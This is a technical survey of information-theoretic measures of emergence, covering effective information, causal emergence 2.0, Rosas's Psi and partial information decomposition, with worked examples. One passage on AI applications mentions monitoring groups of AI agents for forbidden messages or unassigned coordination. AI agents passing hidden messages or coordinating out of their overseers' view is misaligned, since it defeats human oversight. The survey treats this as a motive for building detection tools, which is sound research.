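# Measuring Emergence and Organisation in Brains, Cellular Automata and Neural Networks

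## What a measure of emergence is and what it must be given

Emergence occurs when a system of many interacting parts has properties that the parts lack on their own. A glass of water is wet, for example, though a single water molecule is not. In *Emergence*, a survey running from physics to sociology, McKenzie (2025) treats this novelty as the defining feature of an emergent property. Writers have associated emergence with many other features, including order, unpredictability and irreducibility, but McKenzie notes that nobody has established whether any of them is necessary or sufficient for novelty.

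Since the early 2010s, several research groups have tried to measure emergence. Each group's formula takes a record or model of how a system changes from moment to moment and returns a number for how much happens at a scale larger than the system's parts. Researchers have computed these numbers for brain recordings, cellular automata, ecosystems and trained neural networks.

### A glider in the Game of Life

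The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead and all change together by one fixed rule. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Every other cell is dead at the next step. One pattern of five live cells, the glider, reappears every four steps in the same shape, one cell further along a diagonal, until it hits something.

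*Emergence Explained* points out that the rule only turns individual cells on and off and contains no glider algorithm. *On Complexity and Emergence* notes that the word "glider" belongs to the larger description and is absent from the language of states and neighbourhoods that defines the automaton.

A measure of emergence compares two descriptions of the same board, whereas a program that scans for a glider's shape finds it only because the programmer already knew the shape. On a board of 15 by 15 cells whose edges wrap round, the full description is a list of 225 live-or-dead values, so there are 2²²⁵ possible boards, about 5 × 10⁶⁷. If the board holds only one glider, the glider's position (225 places), heading (four directions) and stage in its four-step cycle determine the whole board, which leaves 3,600 possibilities. The short description also has a simple law of its own, since the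 glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, while knowing the state of a single cell barely narrows down the future. "The glider is there" can then mean that some short description predicts its own future well, although individual cells do not.

Such a test does not settle an old disagreement about the status of gliders. *Emergence Explained* calls them epiphenomena of the rule, while *Emergence, causation and storytelling* (2016) counts the structures of the Game of Life as real, though visible only at a higher level of description. Both positions are compatible with any score a glider might get.

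### The vocabulary, with two coins

Two coins are enough to define the terms. Someone tosses both again at each step. With probability 0.9, a matching pair is followed by a matching pair, and a differing pair by a differing pair. With probability 0.1, a matching pair is followed by a differing pair, and a differing pair by a matching one. The tosses are otherwise random. This is the smallest case of an example that *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) gives for any number of bits.

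A microstate is a full description of all the parts at one moment, here one of HH, TT, HT and TH. A macrostate is a coarser description that several microstates share: "matching" covers HH and TT. The rule that sorts microstates into macrostates is a coarse-graining. A macro variable is any quantity computed from the microstate, such as whether the coins match, or how many heads there are. The transition matrix gives the probability of each next state for each present one:

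| Now | Next: HH | Next: TT | Next: HT | Next: TH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| TT | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| HT | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| TH | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Entropy is the uncertainty in a variable, measured in bits: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, two fair coins have 2 bits, and an event that happens nine times in ten has 0.469 bits. Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty left in Y once X is known. The uncertainty about whether the coins will match at the next step is 1 bit. Knowing whether they match now reduces it to 0.469 bits, so the mutual information is 0.531 bits. Knowing either coin alone doesn't reduce it at all.

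### Weak and strong emergence

Knowing both coins reduces the uncertainty about the next pair from 2 bits to 1.469, a gain of 0.531 bits, which is the same as the gain from knowing only whether they match. The full microstate must contain everything the macro variable contains, because it determines whether the coins match. Yet neither coin alone carries any of this information. The measures treat this as weak emergence, in which the microstate determines the macrostate but a description at the larger scale still adds something.

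Strong emergence is a much larger claim. *Varieties of Emergence* calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. No formula in the families described below tests for that. Rosas and colleagues build the weaker relation into their mathematics by requiring that a macro variable not improve predictions of the future made from the complete present microstate. "More than the sum of the parts" therefore means more than the parts taken separately, not more than all of them together.

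The word "weak" also has competing definitions. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, proposed what he called an innocent form of emergence, which Rosas and colleagues summarise as covering properties that one can derive only by exhaustive simulation. They say their own theory fits neither that definition nor the strong one, because it concerns prediction rather than explanation. *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (2022) suggests, without claiming proof, that some large-scale properties of the Game of Life may be strongly emergent, because simple models built from the rules gave no useful hint of their numerical values. That looks more like a missing shortcut than a failure of deduction, since anyone can run the rules and read off what happens in a finite run.

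A different use of the word causes more confusion in discussions of AI. "Emergent abilities" of language models, as Jason Wei and colleagues used the phrase in 2022, are gains in performance that appear suddenly as models grow. Researchers dispute how much of the suddenness comes from the way the tests are scored. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) distinguish this sense from their own, which concerns how information is distributed among the parts of one system and does not depend on a test score jumping between a small system and a large one. A model could have either kind without the other.

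### What organisation adds

Two coins and a rule about matching are enough to produce weak emergence, so a positive score alone means little. Organisation requires structure that lasts and parts with different roles. The glider's structure lasts, since it keeps its form while the cells that compose it change. With the coins, a run of matches or mismatches lasts only ten steps on average, and the two coins are interchangeable, so they have no distinct roles.

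Riedl and Rosas connect roles to the mathematics by arguing that parts that are clones of one another, or perfectly synchronised, cannot complement each other because they can only repeat the same information. This rules out complementary roles among copies, but parts without roles can still produce a positive score, as the coins show. McKenzie describes another pattern that many scientists would call organisation, in which modules form at a scale between the parts and the whole and interact only weakly with one another. To find roles or modules, an investigator has to look at both the total score and how it depends on particular parts.

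### Substrate independence

We could replace the coins with two neurons that fire or stay silent, or with two software agents that vote yes or no. If the transition matrix stays the same, so does every calculation above. The formula is substrate independent, meaning that it refers only to states and probabilities. Riedl and Rosas call their criterion "substrate-agnostic" in this sense. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, list bird flocks, ecosystems, organoids (small lab-grown tissues), brains and deep networks among the systems researchers have examined with information measures of emergence. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) mentions brain scans and gene networks among the uses of a rival measure.

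Using the same formula does not make scores comparable across all systems, however. Rajpal and Goodman computed one such score in an artificial network of 500 units, and it was negative throughout training, largely because the formula subtracts the same information many times when many units share it. They interpreted only the changes in the score. Comparing its level with that of a ten-bird flock would be meaningless. They also use "invariance to the substrate" to mean that networks with different fixed settings learn to represent the same thing. That finding about the networks is different from substrate independence, which is a property of the formula.

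### Three families of measures

*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) identifies two theories as the most prominent, and a third approach belongs alongside them.

- Erik Hoel's family computes effective information (EI), the mutual information between present and next state when an experimenter sets the present state uniformly at random, and finds causal emergence where EI is higher for the macrostates than for the microstates.
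- Fernando Rosas's family asks whether a macro variable predicts the system's future beyond what the parts, taken separately, predict.
- The third family, which includes the work of Barnett and Seth (2023), in *Dynamical independence*, looks for a large-scale process with dynamical laws of its own, so that its past predicts its future as well as the full microstate does.

The coins already pull these apart. EI is 0.531 bits for the four microstates and 0.531 bits for the two macrostates, so Hoel's gain is zero. Rosas's practical score, written Ψ (psi), takes the macro variable's information about its own next value and subtracts what each part tells about that value:

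Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here V is the macro variable and the Xᵢ are the parts. For the coins, the quantity is 0.531 − 0 − 0 = 0.531, which is positive. The match also passes the third test, since knowing both coins predicts the next match no better than knowing the present match does. Hoel and Rosas both call their quantities "causal emergence", but this system has only Rosas's kind.

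### What the user must choose

None of the formulas can be applied directly to an object such as a brain or a language model. Someone first has to choose the parts, the time step, the macro variable and the distribution of states, and each choice can change the result.

Rosas and colleagues state that emergence in their theory is always relative to a chosen division into parts. We can describe the two coins by a different pair of bits, whether they match and what the first coin shows, without changing the information they contain. But one part is now the match itself, which provides 0.531 bits of information about its own future, so Ψ falls to zero. *Greater than the parts* (2021) makes the same point in a footnote about a logic gate whose output depends on whether two input bits differ. Under one labelling the information exists only in the combination, while under another a single variable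 carries all of it. Such relabelling doesn't change EI for the four microstates. A language model has no obvious division into parts, since a part could be a neuron, an attention head (a unit that moves information between words) or a whole layer, as Riedl and Rosas observe.

The time step matters because predictive information decays. The match carries 0.531 bits over one toss and about 0.008 over ten. With a step of one update, one also has to predict a glider's phase in its cycle, which is constant with a step of four. Rajpal and Goodman report that even the trend of Ψ during training depends on how they sample the data in time.

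The macro variable V is often the hardest choice. For the lone glider on the 225-cell board, with all 3,600 of its states equally likely, V could be the glider's position, heading and phase. This V predicts its own next value perfectly, which is worth 11.8 bits. Each cell alone gives only about 0.15 bits about that value, but the total over all 225 cells is nearly 35 bits. Ψ subtracts this total from the 11.8 bits, which leaves about −23. The total is so large because any live cell shows roughly where the glider is, so the same information is counted many times. Rosas and colleagues warn that a negative Ψ is inconclusive, so this result does not rule out emergence. For their own Game of Life experiment, they chose a different V, the types of pattern on the board regardless of position.

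Trying every coarse-graining is rarely possible. There are 15 ways to group the states of two bits, 4,140 for three bits and about 10.5 billion for four. Hoel's theory needs either a coarse-graining given in advance or a search for the one with the highest EI, which Yuan and colleagues describe as hard for large systems. Rosas and colleagues prove that one can test whether some emergent variable exists without specifying it, but Riedl and Rosas say the full calculation becomes intractable at six or more parts.

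The last thing a measure must be given is a distribution of states. Suppose one coin always copies another, and the first happened to show heads throughout the recording. The observed mutual information is zero, because nothing varied. An experimenter who set the first coin at random would find 1 bit. EI uses states set at random, while Ψ is usually computed from the states the system visited during the recording. Neither distribution suits every purpose. Boards drawn uniformly at random from the 2²²⁵ possible boards would almost never contain a lone glider, and a recording of a brain at rest leaves out most of what the brain can do.

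Riedl and Rosas recommend fixing these choices on theoretical grounds and reporting at least one alternative for the parts, the macro variable and the time step. They add another choice, the redundancy measure, which is a rule for counting information that several parts share.

### Why people want such measures for AI

Someone has to describe a forbidden message before a monitor can search a group of AI agents for it, or a known mechanism before a monitor can search a network for it. A score calculated from states and probabilities might reveal organisation that nobody thought to look for, such as a lasting division of labour among agents whose designers never assigned one. AI safety funders have taken an interest in this research. The acknowledgements of *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (2026) name the Safeguarded AI programme of ARIA, a British public research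 funder, and the UK AI Security Institute supported Rosas's work with Riedl.

The obstacle is the macro variable, because a monitor that must be given one in advance can only look for something its users already have in mind. Barnett and Seth therefore emphasise discovering the variables from data. *Unsupervised agent discovery* describes a similar approach to finding agents directly, in which a program groups variables by their mutual information and checks whether each group is separate enough from the rest to count as an agent.

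## Theory: comparing causal strength across scales

In 2013 Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed that a coarse description of a system can capture stronger causal relationships than a detailed one. A researcher can test this on a small system by putting it into each of its possible states equally often, recording which state comes next, and computing the effective information (EI). The researcher then sorts the states into groups and computes EI again, repeating this for every possible grouping. The amount of causal emergence is the highest EI among the groupings minus the EI of the ungrouped states.

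The theory describes a system as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one, so the calculation requires only the transition matrix.

### Effective information

Each row of a transition matrix gives the probabilities of the next state after an experimenter has set the present one. The average of all the rows gives the same probabilities for someone who doesn't know which state the experimenter chose. EI measures how far a typical row departs from that average. The formula, as Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, gives it for n states, is:

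EI = (1/n) Σᵢ D(rowᵢ ‖ average row)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses in bits how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Noise lowers EI, because a state that could lead anywhere tells us little about what follows. Convergence lowers it too: when many states lead to the same successor, it hardly matters which of them the experimenter chose. Hoel's determinism and degeneracy track these two effects:

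determinism = 1 − (average entropy of the rows) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − (entropy of the average row) / log₂ n

EI = log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy)

Four chains with four states each show how the terms combine:

| Chain | Determinism | Degeneracy | EI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state has a successor of its own | 1 | 0 | 2 bits |
| Every state leads to the same successor | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
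| Two states lead at random to one of the first three; the other two both lead to the fourth | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1 bit |
| Every state leads anywhere at random | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

The factor log₂ n measures the size of the description. A two-position switch that controls a lamp has an EI of 1 bit, while a dial with 256 settings that controls 256 levels of brightness has an EI of 8 bits, although both work perfectly. Grouping states always reduces log₂ n, so a grouped description can have a higher EI than the ungrouped one only if determinism minus degeneracy rises by a larger factor than log₂ n falls.

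### The eight-state chain

Hoel's simplest example has eight states. Each of the first seven leads to any of those seven, itself included, with probability 1/7. The eighth always leads back to itself.

Suppose an experimenter sets each state equally often. Each of the eight states then turns up next with probability 1/8, so the entropy of the average row is 3 bits. A wandering state leaves log₂ 7 = 2.807 bits of uncertainty about its successor and the eighth state leaves none, which makes the average 7/8 × 2.807 = 2.456 bits. Hence:

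EI = 3 − 2.456 = 0.544 bits

Determinism is only 0.18 and degeneracy is zero. Most of the information comes from the eighth state. Setting the system to that state yields 3 bits, compared with 0.19 bits for any other state.

Now group the seven wandering states into one macrostate. To set it, the experimenter picks one of its seven members at random. The next state is certain to be another member, just as the eighth state is certain to return to itself. The grouped chain has two macrostates with perfectly reliable and separate successors, so its EI is 1 bit, the highest that any grouping reaches. The gain is 0.456 bits. (Hoel prints 0.55 bits for the small scale and 0.45 for the gain.)

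The gain grows with the number of wandering states. In a chain of 1,000 states, 999 of them wandering, EI is about 0.011 bits at the small scale and still 1 bit after grouping.

Causal emergence doesn't require noise. Hoel also describes a network of six AND gates, each of which switches on only if both its inputs were on. The network is deterministic, but so many of its states converge on the same successors that degeneracy is 0.59 and EI is 2.43 bits out of a possible 6. The best grouping removes the convergence and raises EI to 3 bits.

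### Why a smaller description can score higher

Discarding detail cannot create information, so these gains need an explanation. Hoel bases his on Claude Shannon's theory of noisy communication channels. The amount of information that gets through a channel depends on how often the sender uses each input signal. The channel's capacity is the most information that any choice of these frequencies can get through. Hoel treats a transition matrix as a channel that turns interventions into effects, and a coarse-graining as a code for using that channel well.

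He illustrates this with a four-state version of the chain, in which the system moves randomly among three states but never leaves the fourth. A sender who treats every state as a separate signal sends 2 bits per step, but only 0.81 bits get through. A sender who only distinguishes the fourth state from the other three sends 1 bit per step, and all of it gets through. A twelve-bit message takes six steps by the first method, probably with many errors, and twelve steps by the second, with no errors.

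Grouping changes how often the experimenter makes each intervention. In the eight-state chain, the experimenter sets the informative eighth state one time in eight before grouping and half the time afterwards. Some systems therefore cannot gain from grouping. If the rows of the matrix are rearrangements of one another and the columns have equal totals, setting every state equally often is already the best choice, so no grouping can raise EI.

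Leaving states out of a model also changes the frequencies. In another of Hoel's chains, six states lead to any state at random and the other two always lead back to themselves. Leaving out the six random states raises EI from 0.63 bits to 1 bit, and Hoel counts this as causal emergence too. The smaller model scores higher because it omits the unpredictable states. Anyone who compares two EI scores therefore needs to know whether both models cover the same states.

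### The objection to uniform interventions

The most persistent criticism concerns those frequencies. If the eight-state chain keeps the experimenter's original settings, the wandering group comes up seven times in eight and the eighth state once. The mutual information between the present macrostate and the next is then 0.544 bits, exactly the small-scale value. It is a general theorem that the coarse description never carries more mutual information than the fine one if both use the same distribution of states. All of Hoel's gain in EI comes from giving each scale its own uniform distribution. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a similar criticism in 2017.

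Hoel's defence is that a causal claim concerns what would happen under intervention, not what a system usually does. Setting every state with equal probability works like a randomised trial. Someone who tests a light switch compares "up" with "down" and doesn't weight each position by the number of atomic arrangements that would realise it. The defence is convincing for a switch, which a person can flip directly, but weaker for a macrostate that people can set only by choosing among its microstates. The thousand-state chain also shows how much the small-scale score depends on how the states are listed, since dividing the equivalent wandering states more finely lowers the score almost to zero without changing anything the two-state description covers.

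A broader reply is that EI is only one way to measure causation. In *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2022) applied a dozen measures from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields to a single model. The model had 16 microstates in two groups of eight and moved from one group to the other at each step. The macroscale was the alternation between groups. They varied the noise and convergence among the microstates and used three distributions of interventions: uniform, observed, and local (restricted to states similar to the current one).

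Every measure except overall EI under the observed distribution gave a higher value at the macroscale in at least some conditions, and the gains were greatest when the microstates were noisy. The theorem rules out a gain in overall EI under that distribution, but some individual transitions still scored higher at the macroscale.

The agreement is weaker evidence than a dozen independent confirmations would be. Comolatti and Hoel attribute it to nearly all the measures combining the same two ingredients, which makes them tend to move together. The model also favours the macroscale, because the alternation between groups remains perfectly deterministic however noisy the microstates become. The study does show that the result isn't peculiar to EI, but a single model can't establish how often a macroscale would score higher in systems that weren't built to demonstrate it.

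### Causal Emergence 2.0

Those two ingredients are the basis of the revised theory that Hoel put forward in 2025 in *Causal Emergence 2.0*. The sufficiency of a cause c for an effect e is the probability that e follows c. Its necessity is 1 minus the probability that e follows when some other state occurs instead of c. Adding the two and subtracting 1 gives the combined score CP, short for "causal primitives":

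CP = sufficiency + necessity − 1 = P(e | c) − P(e | not c)

CP is how much a cause raises the probability of its effect, averaged over all the transitions in the system. In the eight-state chain, a wandering state leads to a given successor with probability 1/7. The other seven states lead there with an average probability of 6/49, so the cause raises the probability by only 0.02. The eighth state raises the probability of its own return from 0 to 1. The average over all transitions is 0.14, and it rises to 1 after the states are grouped.

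A second version of CP replaces sufficiency with determinism and necessity with specificity, which is 1 minus degeneracy. This version equals determinism minus degeneracy, which is EI without the size factor. With it, the eight-state chain's CP rises from 0.18 to 1. All CP values below use this second version.

Dropping the size factor changes whether some systems count as causally emergent. Take eight states in two blocks of four, where each state leads at random to any member of its own block. EI is 1 bit for both the states and the blocks, so the system is not causally emergent in version 1.0. It is causally emergent in version 2.0, because CP rises from 0.33 for the states to 1 for the blocks. The same is true of the two coins from the earlier example, whose EI is 0.531 bits at both scales but whose CP rises from 0.27 for the four microstates to 0.53 for "matching" and "differing".

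Hoel uses the two-block system to answer the complaint about uniform interventions. The observed distribution gives both blocks equal weight, so the gain in CP appears without any reweighting between the scales. That meets the objection in its original form, but the gain now comes from the coarser description of the states. Both descriptions convey exactly 1 bit per step, and the coarse one scores higher because it is easier to predict which block the system will be in than which exact state. A critic can reasonably call this efficient compression. Hoel considers the reduced uncertainty a causal contribution in itself, and argues that a measure of compression alone could not identify it. The calculation is consistent with both readings.

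Version 2.0 also no longer searches for a single best scale. It merges states step by step, from the microstates to a coarse endpoint, and measures each scale's contribution as the increase in CP over the previous scale. One of Hoel's examples has eight states, four of which share the same transition probabilities. CP starts at 0.66 and rises as these four merge, reaching 1 when they form a single macrostate. Further merging doesn't increase CP, so the later scales contribute nothing.

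The endpoint is the grouping with the greatest total gain or, if several tie, the one that merges the fewest states. Hoel recommends taking the longest available path from the microstates to that endpoint. Because CP cannot exceed 1, the gain is at most 1 minus the small-scale value, and this limit can be calculated without finding a path.

The distribution of credit along the path gives a further quantity, emergent complexity. If pᵢ is the share of the total gain that belongs to step i, then:

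emergent complexity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

This is zero when one scale receives all the credit and highest when every step contributes equally. Hoel compared two similar eight-state systems, one with two plain blocks of four and another in which one state in each block differed from the other three. The second had intermediate structure along the path, and its emergent complexity was 2.07 bits, compared with 1.67 for the first. These values depend on the chosen path, and Hoel lists reliance on a single path as a limitation.

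### Groupings that merge unlike states

Other criticisms concern what a coarse-graining groups together. *Causal Emergence* (Eberhardt and Lee, 2022) argues that version 1.0's macro variables lead to significantly ambiguous interventions. It also argues that marginalisation and abstraction do not commute in version 1.0, meaning that the result depends on which is done first. Marginalisation drops a variable, such as the state of a system at an intermediate moment, and abstraction is coarse-graining.

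Raising total cholesterol has no definite effect on the heart, because the total combines two kinds of cholesterol with different effects and doesn't specify how much of each to add. Hoel's rule resolves this kind of ambiguity by assigning equal probability to every microstate in a macrostate. The effect can then be calculated, but nothing in the system requires those proportions.

Hoel's second example groups unlike states. It resembles the eight-state chain, except that each of the seven wandering states has its own set of transition probabilities. EI is 0.81 bits for the microstates and 1 bit after grouping the seven. This grouping is less troubling than it looks because the seven differ only in their transition probabilities within the group. None of them ever leads to the eighth state, so the next macrostate is the same whichever one the experimenter picks.

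The trouble is real when members of a group have different chances of leaving it. A chain with three states, A, B and C, is enough to show this:

| Now | Next: A | Next: B | Next: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

EI is 0.741 bits for the three states and 0.758 bits under the best grouping, which combines A and B, so under version 1.0 this counts as causal emergence. But "set the system to the A–B group" is ambiguous, because A never leads directly to C and B does so one time in five. The grouped model uses the average probability of moving to C, which is 0.1.

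In the same chain, skipping the intermediate moments and then grouping the states gives a different answer from grouping first. In the grouped model, a system that starts in the A–B group is still there after two steps with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The detailed model, started at A or B with equal probability, gives 0.84, because after one step the system is more often in A, from which it cannot leave the group directly. After ten steps the two probabilities are about 0.35 and 0.47. The macro model with the higher EI therefore makes worse predictions over any period longer than one step.

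Version 2.0 addresses both criticisms with a consistency check. Hoel starts a random walker from each state in turn and tracks its probabilities for five steps in both the detailed and the grouped model. If the probabilities differ at all between the two models, he discards the grouping. The check would reject the A–B group and accept both of Hoel's eight-state examples. For groupings that pass, the grouped model predicts its own future correctly, and an intervention on a macrostate has one definite effect at that scale.

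However, an exact test works only on exact matrices. When probabilities are estimated from data, two states will almost never have exactly equal chances of leaving a group, so a user would have to decide how large a difference to tolerate. A loose tolerance would again allow some of the groupings that Eberhardt and Lee object to.

### Engineering Emergence

The newest version of the theory, in Jansma and Hoel's *Engineering Emergence* (2025), extends version 2.0 from one path to every path and no longer restricts the analysis to consistent groupings. They report that checking for consistency did not significantly change their results, but they don't show the data. Eberhardt and Lee's criticism therefore still applies to this version. In the three-state chain above, grouping A with B would raise CP from 0.47 to 0.76 and be credited for the increase, even though the grouped model incorrectly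 predicts what happens after two steps.

Jansma and Hoel point out that most of the 4,140 possible groupings of eight states are poor descriptions. In a six-state example, CP is 0.63 before grouping. One grouping lowers it to 0.13, because its macrostates mix unrelated behaviour and have unpredictable successors. Another grouping of the same size, which sorts the six states into three natural pairs, raises CP to 0.84. The effect on CP therefore depends on which states are grouped together, and reducing the number of states is not enough to raise it.

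The method credits each grouping only with the amount by which its CP exceeds the highest CP of any finer grouping from which it can be built. In a five-state system with one source state, a cycle of two states and two sinks where the system ends up, only five of the 52 groupings earn credit. The grouping into source, cycle and sinks earns the most, as it should. The credits do not generally add up to the maximum CP, so they are better used to rank scales than to divide a fixed total among them.

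For larger systems, Jansma and Hoel replace the full search with a greedy one. The program tries every merger of two states, keeps the one that gives the highest CP, and repeats until a single group remains. To avoid depending on one sequence of choices, it follows several of the best first mergers. This allowed them to study networks of 40 states, which can be grouped in about 1.6 × 10³⁵ ways.

They grew these networks by adding states that were more likely to connect to already well-connected ones, and varied the strength of this bias. Credit was concentrated near the microstates when the bias was weak and near the coarsest groupings when it was strong. It was spread most widely and unevenly around the strength that produces scale-free networks, in which a few states have very many connections. They sampled only five networks at each setting, so the strength at which the change occurs is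 approximate.

Jansma and Hoel also used cycles to design systems with a single emergent scale. One example has two separate cycles of four states each, in which the system stays where it is with probability 0.2 and moves to the next state with probability 0.8. Its CP is 0.76. Merging only one of the cycles into a macrostate lowers CP slightly, to 0.75. Merging each cycle into its own macrostate raises it to 1, because the system never leaves the cycle in which it starts. Part of a cycle is no simpler than the whole, so no intermediate grouping raises CP above 0.76. The number of macrostates at the emergent scale equals the number of cycles, which the designer can choose.

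These designed systems are useful for testing any proposed measure because the right answer is known in advance. They also show that a greedy search, which picks each merger for its immediate effect, has little to guide it toward a valuable grouping when reaching it takes several mergers that bring no immediate gain.

### The need for a known transition matrix

Other shortcuts avoid searching through groupings altogether. One uses singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix preserves different patterns in its input. Hoel adapts this method in *Causal Emergence 2.0*. He finds one positive contribution (0.61) for the system with two plain blocks and three (0.489, 0.06 and 0.06) for the system with intermediate structure. This contrast matches the result of the path analysis.

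Another approach fixes the form of the coarse-graining in advance. *A Law of Emergence* (Chen, 2025) averages over square blocks in a simulated magnet, a 64-by-64 grid of atoms that each point up or down. EI per block was 0.03 bits for single atoms, rose to 1.46 bits for blocks of 16 by 16, and fell to 1.08 bits for blocks of 32 by 32. Chen interprets the peak as a law that causal power is greatest at a middle scale. Larger blocks average out more noise, but distant parts of a very large block cannot respond together within one step.

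The evidence doesn't yet support a law. The derivation in the main text finds a peak in a lower bound on EI, which need not coincide with a peak in EI itself. The maximum possible EI also differs between scales, because a single atom can convey at most 1 bit, while a block average can take many values and so can convey more. Chen's other test is a simulation of 400 agents that communicate through marks left in their surroundings. Its peak of 0.86 bits is only about 0.1 bits above the neighbouring values, and each value has a standard error of around 0.05 bits.

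These shortcuts still require knowing how the system behaves from each of its possible states, as every version of the theory has. Jansma and Hoel acknowledge that they assume a complete and correct transition matrix. That is reasonable for a chain with eight states, but a system of twenty parts that can each be on or off has about a million states, and its transition matrix has about a trillion entries.

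Observational data fill such a matrix unevenly, because a system visits some states often and others never. Setting the states uniformly gives every row equal weight, including rows with no data. An investigator must then intervene to produce the missing states, supply them from a model, or leave them out. Hoel's example with the six random states showed that leaving states out can alone raise the score.

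One response is to learn a coarse model from recordings. Yuan and colleagues describe a neural network called Neural Information Squeezer Plus, which searches for macro variables and their dynamics by maximising EI. Its developers have applied it to simulated and brain data. EI is then calculated from the fitted model, and is only as reliable as the model's predictions for states absent from the recordings. Yuan and colleagues also point out that maximising EI is an objective way to choose a coarse-graining only if there is one best solution. If two groupings tie, the investigator still has to choose between them.

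## Theory: information held jointly by the parts

An exclusive-or (XOR) gate takes two bits and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If both inputs are fair coin tosses, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 to someone who sees only one of them, but known to someone who sees both. Each input alone therefore carries 0 bits of information about the output, and the two together carry 1 bit.

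This is synergy, information available only from the parts taken together. The two coins whose matching tends to persist also have synergy. Effective information does not account for it, but Rosas and his colleagues based their theory of causal emergence on it.

### Splitting information into four portions

Synergy has two counterparts, redundancy and unique information. If both inputs are copies of the output, either one supplies the whole bit, so the bit is redundant. If the output copies the first input and does not depend on the second, the bit is unique information from the first. *Greater than the parts* uses a pair of eyes to illustrate the difference between redundancy and synergy. Information about an object's colour is redundant because either eye alone can provide it, while information about stereoscopic depth is synergistic because it requires both.

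Redundancy makes a system robust because if one of two copies is lost, the other still holds the information. An XOR gate has no such backup, so losing one input destroys all the information about its output. Riedl and Rosas describe a general trade-off, in which synergy lets a given number of parts encode more but is easier to disrupt.

In 2010 Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced partial information decomposition (PID), which splits the information that several sources carry about a target into these portions. For two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, the equations are:

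I(X₁;Y) = Red + Un₁

I(X₂;Y) = Red + Un₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

An investigator can calculate the three quantities on the left from the probabilities. The right-hand side has four unknowns, so the equations only determine how far synergy exceeds redundancy:

Syn − Red = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y)

For XOR, these equations are enough if no portion can be negative. Neither input alone carries any information about the output, so redundancy and unique information are both zero and synergy is 1 bit. For an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, each input alone carries 0.311 bits about the output and the pair carries 0.811. Synergy therefore exceeds redundancy by 0.189 bits, but the equations don't determine either amount.

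The missing fourth equation is a redundancy function, a rule for calculating Red. A common choice is minimum mutual information (MMI), which Adam Barrett proposed for normally distributed variables:

Red = min{ I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y) }

For the AND gate, MMI gives 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. A rule that allows no redundancy between independent inputs assigns each input 0.311 bits of unique information, which leaves 0.189 bits of synergy.

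MMI compares only the amounts of information that the sources provide, not their content. Suppose the sources are two independent bits and the target is the list of both. Intuitively, each source contributes 1 unique bit, but MMI gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy because both sources provide the same amount of information about the target. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that MMI may be unsuitable for variables that aren't normally distributed, but say that it still gives an upper limit on redundancy. Since the difference between synergy and redundancy is fixed, MMI also gives an upper limit on synergy. It is therefore more likely to overestimate synergy than to miss it.

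### Why no redundancy function satisfies everyone

*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 19 proposed versions of PID and finds no consensus on the best one. No version can have every property that people want from a redundancy function, because some of those properties contradict one another.

*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with three sources to show that three assumptions conflict: no portion of information can be negative, independent sources share no information about a list of themselves, and relabelling the target makes no difference. The first two sources are independent fair bits, the third is their XOR, and the target is the list of all three. The target has four equally likely values, so it contains 2 bits of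 information, and each source supplies 1 bit of it. Three separate bits don't fit into 2, so if no portion can be negative, at least two of the sources must share information about the target. But any two sources are independent and determine the third, so the target is a relabelled list of those two. The other two assumptions therefore imply that no two sources share information about it.

Their main theorem needs only two sources and three assumptions that hold for ordinary mutual information. The assumptions are that no portion of the information is negative, that relabelling changes nothing, and that redundancy obeys a chain rule. Under this rule, the redundancy about a two-part target equals the redundancy about one part plus the redundancy about the other given the first. Let the sources be two independent bits, S₁ and S₂, and let the target consist of S₁ and S₁ XOR S₂.

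- Starting with S₁, the second source carries no information about it, so there is no redundancy. Once S₁ is known, the first source has nothing to add about the XOR, so there is again no redundancy. The total is 0 bits.
- Starting with the XOR, neither source alone carries any information about it. Once the XOR is known, either source determines S₁, which is 1 bit of redundancy. The total is 1 bit.

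The target is the same in both cases. Matthias and colleagues show that any two of the three assumptions can hold together. *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026) adds a similar result that, for three or more sources, no version of PID can keep every portion non-negative and also obey a chain rule for the sources.

Some researchers accept negative portions, which they interpret as misinformation about the target. Liardi and colleagues note that others would drop the requirement that relabelling the target leave the portions unchanged, because they think it matters physically whether a target is a pair of bits or one variable with four values. An amount of synergy means little without knowing the redundancy function used to calculate it.

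### Adding time

PID can describe how a system changes if the sources are the current states of the parts and the target is their joint state at the next step. But because this treats the future state as a single target, it does not distinguish between the parts jointly affecting one part and the parts jointly affecting something that only the whole future state contains.

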